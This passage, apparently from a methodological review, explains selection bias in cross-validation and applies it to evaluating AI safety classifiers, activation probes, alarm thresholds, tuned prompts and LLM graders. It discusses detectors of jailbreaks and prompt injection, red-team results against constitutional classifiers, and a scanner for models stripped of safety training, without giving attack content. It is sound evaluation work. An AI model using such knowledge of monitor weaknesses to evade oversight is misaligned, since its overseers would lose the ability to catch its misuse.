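Bates and colleagues tested the usual 90% intervals from cross-validation on data with 90 cases and 1,000 features, four of which were predictive. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. For a classifier with a 20% error rate on 200 prompts, the usual 90% interval is about ±4.7 percentage points. If the same factor applied, it should be about ±7.4 points.

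Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation allows no unbiased estimate of its own variance, so no formula can fully correct this from one run. Bates and colleagues instead hold out one fold at a time, cross-validate on the rest, and measure the gap between the resulting estimate and the error on the held-out fold. They subtract the part of that gap due to the fold's small size, then average over many splits. In the same setting, their intervals missed 13% or 14% of the time.

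They also call this "nested cross-validation", but they don't use the inner loop to choose anything. To use it on a tuned classifier, a developer would have to put the whole tuning procedure inside it, which makes three loops. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) instead resamples the dataset many times, repeats the cross-validation on each resample, and uses the spread of the results as the standard error. This also requires many more fits.

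### Corrections that need no new fits

Flat cross-validation produces a prediction from every candidate for every example. Two methods use these predictions to estimate the selection bias without further training.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-validation*, treat each fold as a small rehearsal of the choice. In each fold, they compare the error of the overall winner with the error of whichever candidate did best in that fold alone:

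estimated bias = (1/*K*) Σ [*e*ₖ(overall winner) − *e*ₖ(best in fold *k*)]

where *e*ₖ is the error in fold *k*. They add the result to the winner's flat error. Suppose the winning probe makes 10 mistakes on 100 prompts in five equal folds, and the best probe in each fold makes 6 in total. The estimated bias is 4 points, and the corrected error is 14%.

In their example with 4,718 genes and 128 patient samples, they used half the samples for cross-validation and the other half as a test set. The flat error was 4.7%, the corrected error was 7.4%, and the test error was 8%. Over 100 repeats, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

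The correction is unreliable when folds are small, because some candidate will nearly always do very well on a few cases by luck. With 40 samples, ten folds and no signal, it raised the estimated error of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 43.0% to 57.7%, when the true error was 50%. With five folds, the corrected estimate was 52.4%. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the corrected error can be as much as twice the flat error. In an extreme case with many classes and one example per fold, a flat error of 70% could become 140%.

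Their own method uses the bootstrap, which means drawing examples at random with replacement. It starts from a table with one row per example and one column per candidate, filled with the predictions from flat cross-validation. The method then repeats these steps, typically several hundred times or more:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement. On average this picks about 63% of the examples at least once.
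2. Find the candidate with the lowest error on the drawn rows.
3. Record that candidate's error on the rows that the draw missed.

The corrected estimate is the average of the recorded errors. In simulations with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 candidates, flat cross-validation overstated accuracy by up to 17 points, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction gave accuracy estimates 1.3 points lower than nesting on average, and 3.4 points lower with only 20 examples. Its estimates were probably lower because each choice in step 2 uses fewer distinct examples than the real choice does. Results on nine real datasets, with 610 candidates, were similar but varied by dataset.

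The spread of the recorded errors also gives a confidence interval, and Tsamardinos and colleagues found these intervals accurate or slightly too wide. Each recorded error comes from only about a third of the examples, which widens the interval and may make up for the correlations between errors. This could explain the apparent conflict with Bates and colleagues' results.

For a classifier that takes a lot of compute to train, the bootstrap correction is probably the better of the two. It requires the team to keep the predictions of every candidate, including the rejected ones. It can't remove bias that is already in those predictions. If someone selected the features using all the examples, every candidate's predictions will look too accurate, and the corrected estimate will still be too optimistic.

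### When is nesting worth the trouble?

Cawley and Talbot argue for nesting. Using a classifier with only two settings to tune, they compared choosing the settings once on all the data with choosing them again in each fold. Choosing them once gave a lower error on all 13 standard datasets they tested. The median gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the largest was 1.19 points, on a breast cancer dataset. They note that gaps of this size are often as large as the differences between competing methods.

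They also found that the bias differs between methods, which is more worrying. In a common shortcut they examined, researchers choose settings on five training sets, take the median of each setting, and use those medians on all the training sets. With proper tuning, three classifiers had almost the same average rank over the 13 datasets (1.92, 2.00 and 2.08). With the shortcut, one classifier's average rank improved to 1.54, while the other two each had 2.23. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but on five of the datasets the shortcut favoured this classifier significantly more than it favoured one of the others.

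Cawley and Talbot also show that too much tuning can produce a worse classifier. They compared a version that used one scale setting for all the features to a version that had a separate setting for each feature. The second version can do anything the first can, and it usually did better on the score used for tuning, but its test error was significantly lower on only one of 13 datasets. On a heart disease dataset, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version. Nested cross-validation would reveal this damage but wouldn't prevent it. Cawley and Talbot suggest preventing it by tuning fewer settings or stopping the search early.

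Eight years later, Cawley and Wainer argued that nesting is often excessive. They used both flat and nested cross-validation to pick the best of 12 types of classifier for each of 115 datasets. The two methods picked the same type 62% of the time, compared with 8% expected by chance. Among the three strongest types, they agreed 71% of the time. When they disagreed, the difference in accuracy on unseen data was, on average, smaller than the error in the nested estimate itself. Always using the type with the best overall record lost noticeably more accuracy, so it was worth choosing a type for each dataset, but flat cross-validation was good enough for this and takes less computation.

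The two papers are compatible because they answer different questions. A biased score can still pick a good classifier if the bias is about the same for every candidate. Wainer and Cawley say their result doesn't apply to a scientist who wants to show that one method is better than another. This matters in their own rankings, where gradient boosting, which had more settings to tune than its two main rivals, came first by flat cross-validation and third by nested. They also limit their claim to classifiers with few settings (theirs had one to three), and none of their datasets came from text classification.

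A developer who only needs to pick a probe can use flat cross-validation and ignore the score. Nesting, or a correction that takes less compute, is necessary when the score will appear in a report or when one method in a comparison was tuned over many more configurations than the other. For example, a probe tuned over 32 layers and ten penalty strengths has 320 chances to score well by luck, compared with three for a text classifier with one setting tuned over three values.

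Nesting also matters less with plenty of data. In Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations of data with no signal, flat cross-validation underestimated the error by at most 2.7 percentage points with 400 samples and 100 features, but by up to 11.6 points with 40 samples and 1,000 features.

A team that runs nested cross-validation separately for several methods and reports only the best result brings back the bias that Boulesteix and Strobl measured. The team can avoid this by choosing the method in the inner loop, along with the other settings.

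### What a second source of data adds

Omics researchers often have two kinds of measurement on the same people and want to know whether the second is worth collecting. *Sequential double cross-validation for assessment of added predictive ability* (Rodríguez-Girondo, Salo and colleagues, 2016) uses data from 248 people in the Helsinki area, with 137 blood metabolites and 7,380 measurements of gene activity for each. The researchers wanted to predict body mass index seven years later and find out whether they needed both sources.

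Their method runs nested cross-validation twice. The first run predicts each person's outcome from the first source, using a model that was neither fitted nor tuned on that person's data. Subtracting these predictions from the real outcomes leaves residuals, the part of the outcomes not predicted from the first source. The second run uses the second source to predict these residuals. A permutation test then checks whether it predicts them better than chance.

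An AI developer could use the same method to measure what a probe adds to a classifier that reads only the text. The probe's own AUROC doesn't show this, because the probe may catch the same prompts as the text classifier. Since the labels are harmful or acceptable rather than numbers like body mass index, the developer would fit the probe by logistic regression, with the text classifier's score as a fixed starting point. The developer would then compare the error of the text classifier alone with the error of the two together, both on prompts outside the folds used for fitting and tuning.

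The first run has to be nested so that the text classifier scores only prompts it wasn't trained on. Suppose it gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.98 when that prompt was in its training data, and 0.60 when it wasn't. The first score leaves a residual of 0.02 for the probe to explain, and the second leaves 0.40. A developer who used scores from the training data would conclude that the probe adds almost nothing. If the text classifier was never trained or tuned on these prompts, its scores don't have this bias, and only the second run is necessary.

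## How would it be applied to a safety classifier, its features and its threshold?

Developers usually use labelled data to choose a safety classifier's features, fit its weights and set its threshold. Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate of the classifier's false alarms and missed attacks only if all three steps happen inside the loop. The threshold is the easiest to leave out, because developers tend to set it last, after they have seen the scores.

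### Matching the choices

Most of a probe developer's choices have a close counterpart in omics.

| Choice in a safety classifier | Counterpart in omics |
|---|---|
| Layer, or individual activations | Genes or proteins |
| Number of activations or dimensions to keep | Size of the panel |
| Regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small | Hyperparameters, such as the amount of pull in shrunken centroids |
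| Type of probe | Type of classifier |
| Alarm threshold | Diagnostic cut-off, the level at which a laboratory calls a result positive |

Choosing a layer usually causes the milder form of selection bias, but using the labels to build features before cross-validating causes the severe form, as it did with genes. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to tell whether a language model's answer is correct. It used partial least squares, which combines thousands of activations into a few dimensions that vary as closely as possible with the labels, and avoided the severe form by fitting this step on the training folds only.

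A developer can also remove a choice instead of nesting it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) picked one layer per model by its depth, without tuning it against AUROC. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joined the activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector, which leaves no layer to choose but gives the probe many more weights to fit.

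A study that reports only AUROC needs no threshold, but one that reports a false-positive rate should choose the threshold using only the outer training set in each fold.

### A nested protocol for a probe

Suppose a developer has 250 harmful and 250 acceptable prompts, plans to try 32 layers and ten penalty strengths, and wants a false-positive rate of about 1%.

1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds, each with 50 harmful and 50 acceptable prompts. Set one fold aside, which leaves 200 of each kind.
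2. Divide those 400 prompts into five inner folds. For each combination of layer and penalty, fit probes on four folds and score the fifth, until every prompt has a score from a probe that was not fitted on it. Do any rescaling or selection of activations inside these folds too.
3. Choose the combination with the best AUROC, averaged over the inner folds.
4. Take that combination's scores for the 200 acceptable prompts and set the threshold at the third-highest. Only scores above the threshold raise an alarm, so it flags 2 of the 200.
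5. Refit the chosen combination on all 400 prompts, and freeze the probe and threshold.
6. Score the 100 prompts set aside, and count the harmful and acceptable ones flagged.
7. Repeat for the other outer folds and add up the counts. Dividing each total by 250 gives the true-positive and false-positive rates to report.
8. To get the classifier to use, run steps 2 to 5 on all 500 prompts.

Setting the threshold this way requires no extra fits. Because step 7 adds up counts instead of pooling scores, the five probes' scores don't need to be on the same scale.

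Step 4 uses the inner scores because a probe's scores on its own training prompts are too favourable. A threshold based on those scores would be too low and cause too many false alarms on new prompts.

The inner probes in step 4 train on 320 prompts and the refitted one on 400, so their scores may differ slightly in scale. A developer could instead set aside part of the outer training set just for choosing the threshold. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's report on its own attack detector, sets aside 15% for choosing the threshold and deciding when to stop training. In this example, 15% would include only 30 acceptable prompts. Even a threshold at the highest of 30 scores would flag about 3% of new acceptable prompts on average, so a developer with little data is better off using the inner scores. The outer folds test the whole procedure, so the reported rates will reflect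 any harm from a mismatch in scale.

The measure in step 3 should suit the classifier's purpose. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) used training data to choose one of 15 prompts for each of seven models that flagged unsafe images. With the prompt that had the lowest log-loss, which measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the labels, the models caught 17.2% of unsafe test images on average. They caught 30.7% when the prompt was instead chosen to catch the most unsafe images with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. For two of the models, the prompt with the lowest log-loss ranked the training images worse than chance. With only 200 acceptable prompts, however, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate depends on two or three scores, so AUROC is a steadier measure for choosing the layer.

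*A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same outline for controllers, which decide whether a language model should answer, look up evidence, defer to a stronger model or abstain. On 203 logic problems, a controller that sorted the problems into a few groups had a loss of 0.720. Controllers that judged each problem separately had a loss of 0.755, slightly worse than always taking the same action (0.752). With so few examples, the more flexible method performed worse, as in Cawley and Talbot's experiments.

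### The third-highest of 200 scores

The threshold in step 4 flags exactly 1.0% of the acceptable prompts used to set it, but it will flag about 1.5% of new acceptable prompts on average.

A threshold's true false-positive rate is the share of all acceptable prompts that score above it. Suppose the 200 scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The share of that distribution lying above a randomly drawn score is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The 200 scores therefore correspond to 200 uniform random numbers, with the highest score matching the smallest number. The true false-positive rate of a threshold at the third-highest score is the third-smallest of those numbers. In general, for the *k*-th highest of *n* scores,

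true false-positive rate ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*), with mean *k*/(*n* + 1)

For *k* = 3 and *n* = 200 this is Beta(3, 198). Its mean is 3/201, or 1.49%, and its 95% range runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. The true rate has a 68% chance of being above 1% and a 24% chance of being above 2%.

The bias of half a point is small compared with the spread, and both shrink with more data:

| Acceptable prompts | Threshold at | Flagged in the sample | Average true rate | 95% range |
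|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3rd-highest | 1.0% | 1.49% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 21st-highest | 1.0% | 1.05% | 0.65% to 1.5% |
| 20,000 | 201st-highest | 1.0% | 1.005% | 0.87% to 1.15% |

Moving the threshold up to the second-highest of 200 scores lowers the average true rate to 1.0%, but there is still a 40% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%. Even a threshold at the highest score, which flags none of the 200, leaves a 13% chance. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1%, the developer needs at least 299 acceptable prompts, with the threshold at the highest score.

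The same arithmetic applies to the commonly reported true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate if researchers choose the threshold using the test scores. With 200 acceptable test prompts, the chosen threshold would actually flag about 1.5% of acceptable prompts, so the reported true-positive rate is slightly too high for a 1% false-positive rate.

The Beta formula also assumes that nobody used these prompts to fit the probe or choose its layer. In the protocol above, the inner scores help choose the layer and penalty, so the true rate will tend to be slightly higher than the formula predicts. The outer folds' estimate includes this effect, but it is rough. For example, if the developer counts 4 false alarms on the 250 acceptable prompts, the estimated rate is 1.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 4.0%.

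Nesting removes the bias, but 250 acceptable prompts are too few to show that a classifier meets a 1% limit. Acceptable prompts are usually much easier to collect than harmful ones, so a developer can collect several thousand more, use some to set the threshold and others to check it, and use nested cross-validation mainly to estimate the true-positive rate.

Weng and colleagues' thresholds give a rough check on these figures. They set each threshold to flag 5% of about 4,800 safe training images. With that many images, the formula predicts almost no bias. On about 1,260 safe test images from the same benchmark, the average false-positive rate was between 5.4% and 6.0%, depending on how they chose the prompts. An excess of up to one percentage point could be due to chance or a slight difference between the two sets of images. On a second benchmark, the same thresholds flagged 16.2% to 17.4%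 of safe inputs, which is far too many for chance to explain.

### Thresholds chosen on the reported cases

Some published studies set a threshold using data that also goes into the reported result. A few cases show how this affects the result, but not how common the practice is.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner for finding models with removed or altered safety training. For each model, the scanner compares activations on harmful and benign prompts, finds the direction that separates the two groups, and measures the gap between them in standard deviations. A gap above 3.5 counts as a pass, a gap below 2.0 as critical, and anything between as a warning. Messenger originally set these thresholds using the same 14 models used to test them.

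With the original thresholds, 11 of the 14 models (79%) fall in the class that matches their label. Messenger then left out one model at a time, recalculated the thresholds from the other 13, and classified the model left out. This classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%). The threshold for a pass ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, depending on which model was left out.

The two results differ by one model, a version of Llama 3.1 edited to stop it refusing requests. Only two models in the set were edited this way, with gaps of 3.33 and 4.54. When Messenger left one out, the warning class depended entirely on the other. A difference of one model gives little information about the size of the bias, and 10 out of 14 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 42% to 92%.

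Leaving out models also corrects only the thresholds. For each model, the scanner picks a layer and a direction using 16 pairs of prompts, then measures the gap on those same pairs. Messenger resampled the pairs and found an upward bias. One model's gap was 8.37, above its entire 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval instead, and by that standard only two of the seven ordinary instruction-tuned models would pass. Picking the layer and direction on some pairs and measuring the gap on others would address the cause of the bias.

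Messenger argues that two of the four misses were errors in the labels. One of these models, for example, was labelled as normal but complied with 95% of harmful requests. The argument may be right, but checking labels only where the scanner disagrees with them would be another choice made using the test cases. Correcting the two labels would raise the accuracy to 86%, but Messenger still reports 71%.

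Goehausen and Sousa's report is also useful as an example of method, though not as proof that the product works. They tested their detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. The attacks included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads).

In each of five outer folds, Goehausen and Sousa chose the threshold with the best F1 on the data they had kept back, then applied it to the test fold. F1 combines the true-positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The five thresholds were 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. They cover almost half the scale, though Goehausen and Sousa call this "tight clustering". F1 still stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, probably because few samples score in the middle.

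For the headline result, however, they say they used the test-fold predictions to choose the threshold with the best F1 among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They then reported an F1 of 97.4% and a false-positive rate of 1.0% on the same predictions. Elsewhere they say this threshold came from the inner data. If the first description is correct, the 1.0% is a limit they imposed, not a measurement. The choice of data probably makes little difference with this many samples. Their figures imply about 3,260 benign samples, and if a threshold flags 1% of those, its true false-positive rate averages 1.01%, with a 95% range of about 0.7% to 1.4%.

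Their comparisons with competitors are less reliable. For each dataset, they reset their own threshold to match a competitor's published false-positive rate, then scored their detector on the same samples. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates their F1. For all but one competitor, they also show the matched result only where it improves on their headline figure. On a dataset of 125 samples, resetting the threshold raised their F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%, past the best competitor's 88.0%. Part of the gain may be real, because one threshold seldom suits every dataset, but 125 samples are too few to show how much.

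### Checks that can't find the bias

Cho and colleagues compared nested with ordinary cross-validation to see whether tuning had inflated their results.

| Model | Ordinary AUROC | Nested AUROC | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.910 | 0.905 | +0.005 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.761 | 0.788 | −0.026 |

They conclude that tuning did not inflate the results, but this is a weak test because the ordinary run did no tuning. It used eight dimensions throughout, while the nested run chose from ten settings between 1 and 16. Because its setting was fixed in advance, the ordinary run had no selection bias to detect. The difference of −0.026 may mean that tuning helped GPT-2-Large, or it may be noise, since the scores varied by about 0.05 between folds. A stronger test would compare the nested result with the best ordinary result across the same ten settings.

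Their conclusion may still be right. In a separate experiment on Qwen2-7B, the best of eight settings had an AUROC of 0.929 and eight dimensions gave 0.924, so reporting the best setting would have added only 0.005.

Choosing the layer could also bias the results. The main results use the best layer of each model, and the models have 12 to 48 layers. Cho and colleagues write that the nested run chose layers too, but the only settings they list are numbers of dimensions. Qwen2-7B has 28 layers. On the dataset's 817 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.007. If the layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best-of-*m* formula gives a bias of only about 0.006.

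Shuffling the labels can reveal selection bias if the researchers repeat the whole search on the shuffled data, as Boulesteix and Strobl did. Goehausen and Sousa instead compared their detector's finished predictions with shuffled labels. The AUROC was 0.51, which they take as evidence against leakage. But any fixed set of predictions will score about 0.5 against random labels, even if the developers tuned the detector on the test cases. Goehausen and Sousa mention that their software can also retrain the detector on shuffled labels, which would be a more useful check.

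### Where the laboratories set their thresholds

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have enough data to use separate datasets instead of nested cross-validation. For their papers, it matters most whether they set the threshold on the same data they used to calculate the reported rates.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic classifiers that monitor a Claude model's prompts and replies for help with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues describe the successors to these classifiers, and Kramár and colleagues describe the probes for Gemini. The papers mention two public datasets: WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

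| Source | Data that set the threshold | Data behind the reported rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | WildChat and OR-Bench for false alarms, a jailbreak dataset for detections | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts |
| Cunningham and colleagues, earlier systems | Mostly WildChat, at a 0.1% refusal rate | Production traffic and attacks by human testers |
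| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | Not given in the description of the system | A month of production traffic and attacks by human testers |
| Kramár and colleagues | Short attacks and short harmless prompts | Nine kinds of test prompts, including long and multi-turn ones |

All three papers measure false alarms or refusals on data that they don't report using to set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for 0.1% on WildChat. Their three earlier systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, and their final system refused 0.05%. These figures include any correct refusals, so the share of traffic wrongly refused can't be higher.

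Sharma and colleagues blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that were held out in the sense that they used techniques missing from the methods for expanding the training data. However, these attempts belong to the jailbreak dataset on which the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks, so they may have used the attempts to choose the thresholds. Any bias is probably small, because they tuned only two thresholds on thousands of attempts, though all the attempts pursue the same ten questions.

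Cunningham and colleagues used test data for one choice, how to weight a probe and a separate classifier when combining them. They picked the weighting that let through the fewest attacks in a test set of about 7,000 exchanges. Equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so this probably inflated the result very little.

The final system's main robustness result comes from new attacks. Testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%, so the improvement could be luck.

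Kramár and colleagues made the test prompts different from the validation prompts so that they wouldn't tune the threshold to the kind of data they reported on. This is a harder test than nested cross-validation, in which the outer folds come from the same collection as the training data.

A false-positive rate and a detection rate describe the same system only if they come from the same classifier at the same threshold. In Sharma and colleagues' best-known result, testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. They were attacking an early prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The increase of 0.38 points comes from later classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons and were tested with automated attacks, so no single tested system produced both results.

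## How can tuned prompts, graders and pipelines be reported honestly?

A developer who tunes a prompt usually can't list every candidate before the search begins, as the probe developer in the last section could with the 320 combinations of layer and penalty. Typically, a language model reads the current prompt's mistakes, writes a new version and keeps it if it scores better, so each candidate depends on the cases that earlier candidates got wrong. Developers use the same method to tune graders and pipelines, which combine several prompts and settings.

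Each of these searches is still a tuning procedure that takes labelled examples and a budget, such as a number of model calls, and returns one candidate. No weights change, but *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the winner's curse doesn't depend on training.

### How much prompt search can flatter a score

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tuned the two prompts of an AI system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. An automated prompt optimiser was given 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and a budget of 240 runs. The optimiser ended with seven candidates, including the original. The best raised the average validation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 tasks about other topics, the gain was only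 0.079.

Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of answers to training questions. Lumer and colleagues tested whether this list explained the gap and found that it did not raise the score, even on the questions it answered. They attributed the gap to choosing the prompt on a small sample with a noisy grader.

A poor estimate of prompts' performance can still lead to a good choice of prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the scores used to guide the search had a median correlation of 0.20 with the same prompts' scores on unused items, but the chosen prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 percentage points on unused items.

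The damage is much worse if the optimiser is given the test items. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports 95.3% accuracy when the optimiser received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't. This resembles the severe form of selection bias in omics, because the test cases help shape the candidates.

Tuning and test results do not always differ much. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), an automated loop refined prompts on 150 hospital discharge notes, and a single test on another 150 gave similar results. However, the study measured agreement between different prompts, which is probably harder to inflate than agreement with fixed labels.

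### The prompt that won and the rule that found it

A developer who has finished a search can ask how well the winning prompt scored, or how well prompts found in this way work on fresh cases. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, by Zhang and colleagues, defines the second quantity as the performance of a "tune-then-deploy" procedure:

θ(*B*) = E[score of *T*(*D*, *B*, *U*) on a new case]

Here *T* is the search, *D* is the set of examples it uses, *B* is its budget, and *U* is its random choices. The search returns the prompt *T*(*D*, *B*, *U*). The average covers new cases, new sets of examples and new runs of the search. A search with a budget of 500,000 tokens and one with 6.5 million are different procedures, each with its own θ.

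Lumer and colleagues repeated the search with three random seeds, and the average gain on the held-out tasks was 0.107. Someone who wants to use the first prompt should expect a gain of about 0.079, while someone who plans to run the optimiser should expect a gain closer to 0.107.

Nested cross-validation estimates θ directly if the whole search runs again in each outer fold, although each of those searches has slightly fewer examples than the final one. With five outer folds and a budget of 6.5 million tokens per search, the five searches and the final one would take 39 million tokens, six times as many as a single search.

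Cross-validation takes less compute if the developer can list the candidates in advance. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (2026) tunes a pipeline that matches the columns of different databases. The paper runs each setting once on each task, stores the outputs, and does all the cross-validation by looking up scores. This works less well for a search that writes new prompts in response to mistakes, because the search in each fold will write prompts that nobody has run yet.

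### Freezing a shortlist

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN, which needs only one search. It works as follows:

1. Run the search on its own examples and freeze a shortlist of the prompts it found. The main experiments kept 6 or 10.
2. Score every prompt on the shortlist on a separate pool of items.
3. Divide the pool at random into two halves. Use the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, then take the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half.
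4. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

If *s*ₖ is prompt *k*'s score on the first half, its weight is

*q*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*)

where the sum runs over the shortlist. This is soft selection. It is equivalent to picking one prompt at random, with the weights as probabilities. A small *τ* gives nearly all the weight to the best prompt, and a large one spreads it out. Hard selection, which always takes the top scorer, can switch prompts because of a single item when two are nearly tied, and this makes its error harder to calculate. In one simulation, 95% intervals based on hard selection contained the true value only 89.8% of the time near ties, compared with at least 93.7% for soft selection.

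SIREN gets a confidence interval from an item-level bootstrap that doesn't rerun the search. It first calculates how much each item affected the estimate, directly when the item was in the half that supplies the scores and indirectly when it was in the half that sets the weights. It adds up these effects for each item over all ten splits and centres the totals on zero. It then multiplies each total by a random draw from a normal distribution and sums the results. It repeats this last step 2,000 times, and the spread of the sums gives the interval.

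A 95% confidence interval that ignores selection can contain the true score far less than 95% of the time. In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and the usual 95% interval contained the winner's true score only 49.3% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained it 94.4% of the time.

### How much of the gap is luck?

Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the maths and law questions in MMLU-Pro. They used random search and an optimiser called DSPy, each with four budgets. The search used 100 questions, and the separate pool had 1,251 in maths and 1,101 in law.

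The table compares three ways of reporting the result against a common reference. Each figure is the average difference in percentage points over 44 combinations of model and budget.

| Subject and search | Winner's score on the whole pool | Winner chosen on part of the pool, scored on the rest (ten splits) | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
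| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Most of the 1.0 to 3.1 points in the first column of figures comes from the choice of reference rather than from selection bias. The reference is the expected score of the soft rule, which weights the prompts almost equally because the experiments set *τ* to 1 and accuracies lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one of ten prompts is right 40% of the time and the other nine 30%. The best prompt gets a weight of 10.9%, and the soft rule's expected score is 31.1%, so the best prompt would be 8.9 points above the reference without any luck.

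In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with its own target instead of the common reference. The average error of the winner's score then falls from 1.85 points to 0.22, while that of SIREN's estimate stays at 0.24. Both methods give the right answer on whether tuning beat the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases.

The 0.22 points probably understate the winner's luck, though. The analysis treats each prompt's score on the full pool as its true accuracy, so it can't detect a prompt that did well on the whole pool by chance. The middle column of the table, which also uses hard selection, gives a better idea because each winner is scored on items that played no part in choosing it. The winner's score on the whole pool is 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than in that column. Part of that gap arises because choosing on fewer items picks slightly worse prompts, so the selection bias is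 probably below 0.8 points on average. That is plausible for a short list of similar prompts and more than a thousand items.

The choice of target can also change how useful tuning appears. In a follow-up on philosophy and economics questions, the soft rule did worse than the default prompt in 40 of 44 cases. The soft rule mixes ten prompts almost equally, including the bad ones, so this result doesn't show that tuning does harm for a developer who intends to use the best prompt.

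### Comparison with full nested cross-validation

Zhang and colleagues also ran nested cross-validation on the law questions with one model, Qwen3-8B, and the smallest budget. They used five outer folds and four random seeds per fold, for 20 complete reruns of the search. With the prompts the search returned, the model answered 32.38% of the questions in the outer folds correctly. SIREN's average estimate was 32.69%.

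The two figures are close partly because two differences offset each other. The soft rule scored 32.03% on the outer questions, so SIREN's estimate of it was 0.66 points too high, but the soft rule did 0.35 points worse than the prompts the search returned. Both differences are small compared with the standard error, which is 1.4 points for a score near 32% on 1,101 independent questions. The search also drew from a fixed library of configurations, so the comparison doesn't test the harder case, in which the search writes new prompts in response to mistakes.

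A further experiment compared the soft rule from one search with the prompts that repeated searches returned, using five fresh sets of development questions with two seeds each. The difference was −0.47 points, with a 95% interval from −2.98 to 1.89. Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance to count a difference of up to one point as equivalent, and this interval is too wide to show equivalence.

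SIREN's interval covers the variation from drawing a new pool of items, with the shortlist fixed. It doesn't cover variation in the search, which might have produced a better or worse shortlist with other development examples or another seed. Only rerunning the search can measure this effect.

SIREN also needs a separate pool of labelled items. A developer who has one can instead let the search choose a single prompt and score only that prompt on the pool. That score has no selection bias and applies to the prompt the developer will use. SIREN is more useful for comparing searches or budgets, and nested cross-validation is more useful for developers with too few labels to set any aside.

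### Graders revised to agree with people

Many safety evaluations depend on a language-model grader whose prompt was tuned until its verdicts matched human labels. The grader's agreement with those labels therefore overestimates its agreement with new ones.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) held back some labels to check for this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They were grading how faithfully language models turn facts into sentences. They revised the grader's instructions on 540 human-labelled outputs, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, then tested the final instructions with five graders on those outputs and on the 108 they had held back. The table gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect.

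| Grader | 540 tuning labels | 108 held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Agreement fell sharply only for DeepSeek, the one model whose mistakes had guided the revisions. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting. DeepSeek's rate of exact agreement dropped from 54.8% to 48.1%, but chance may account for some of that drop, because a difference between samples of these sizes has a standard error of about 5 points.

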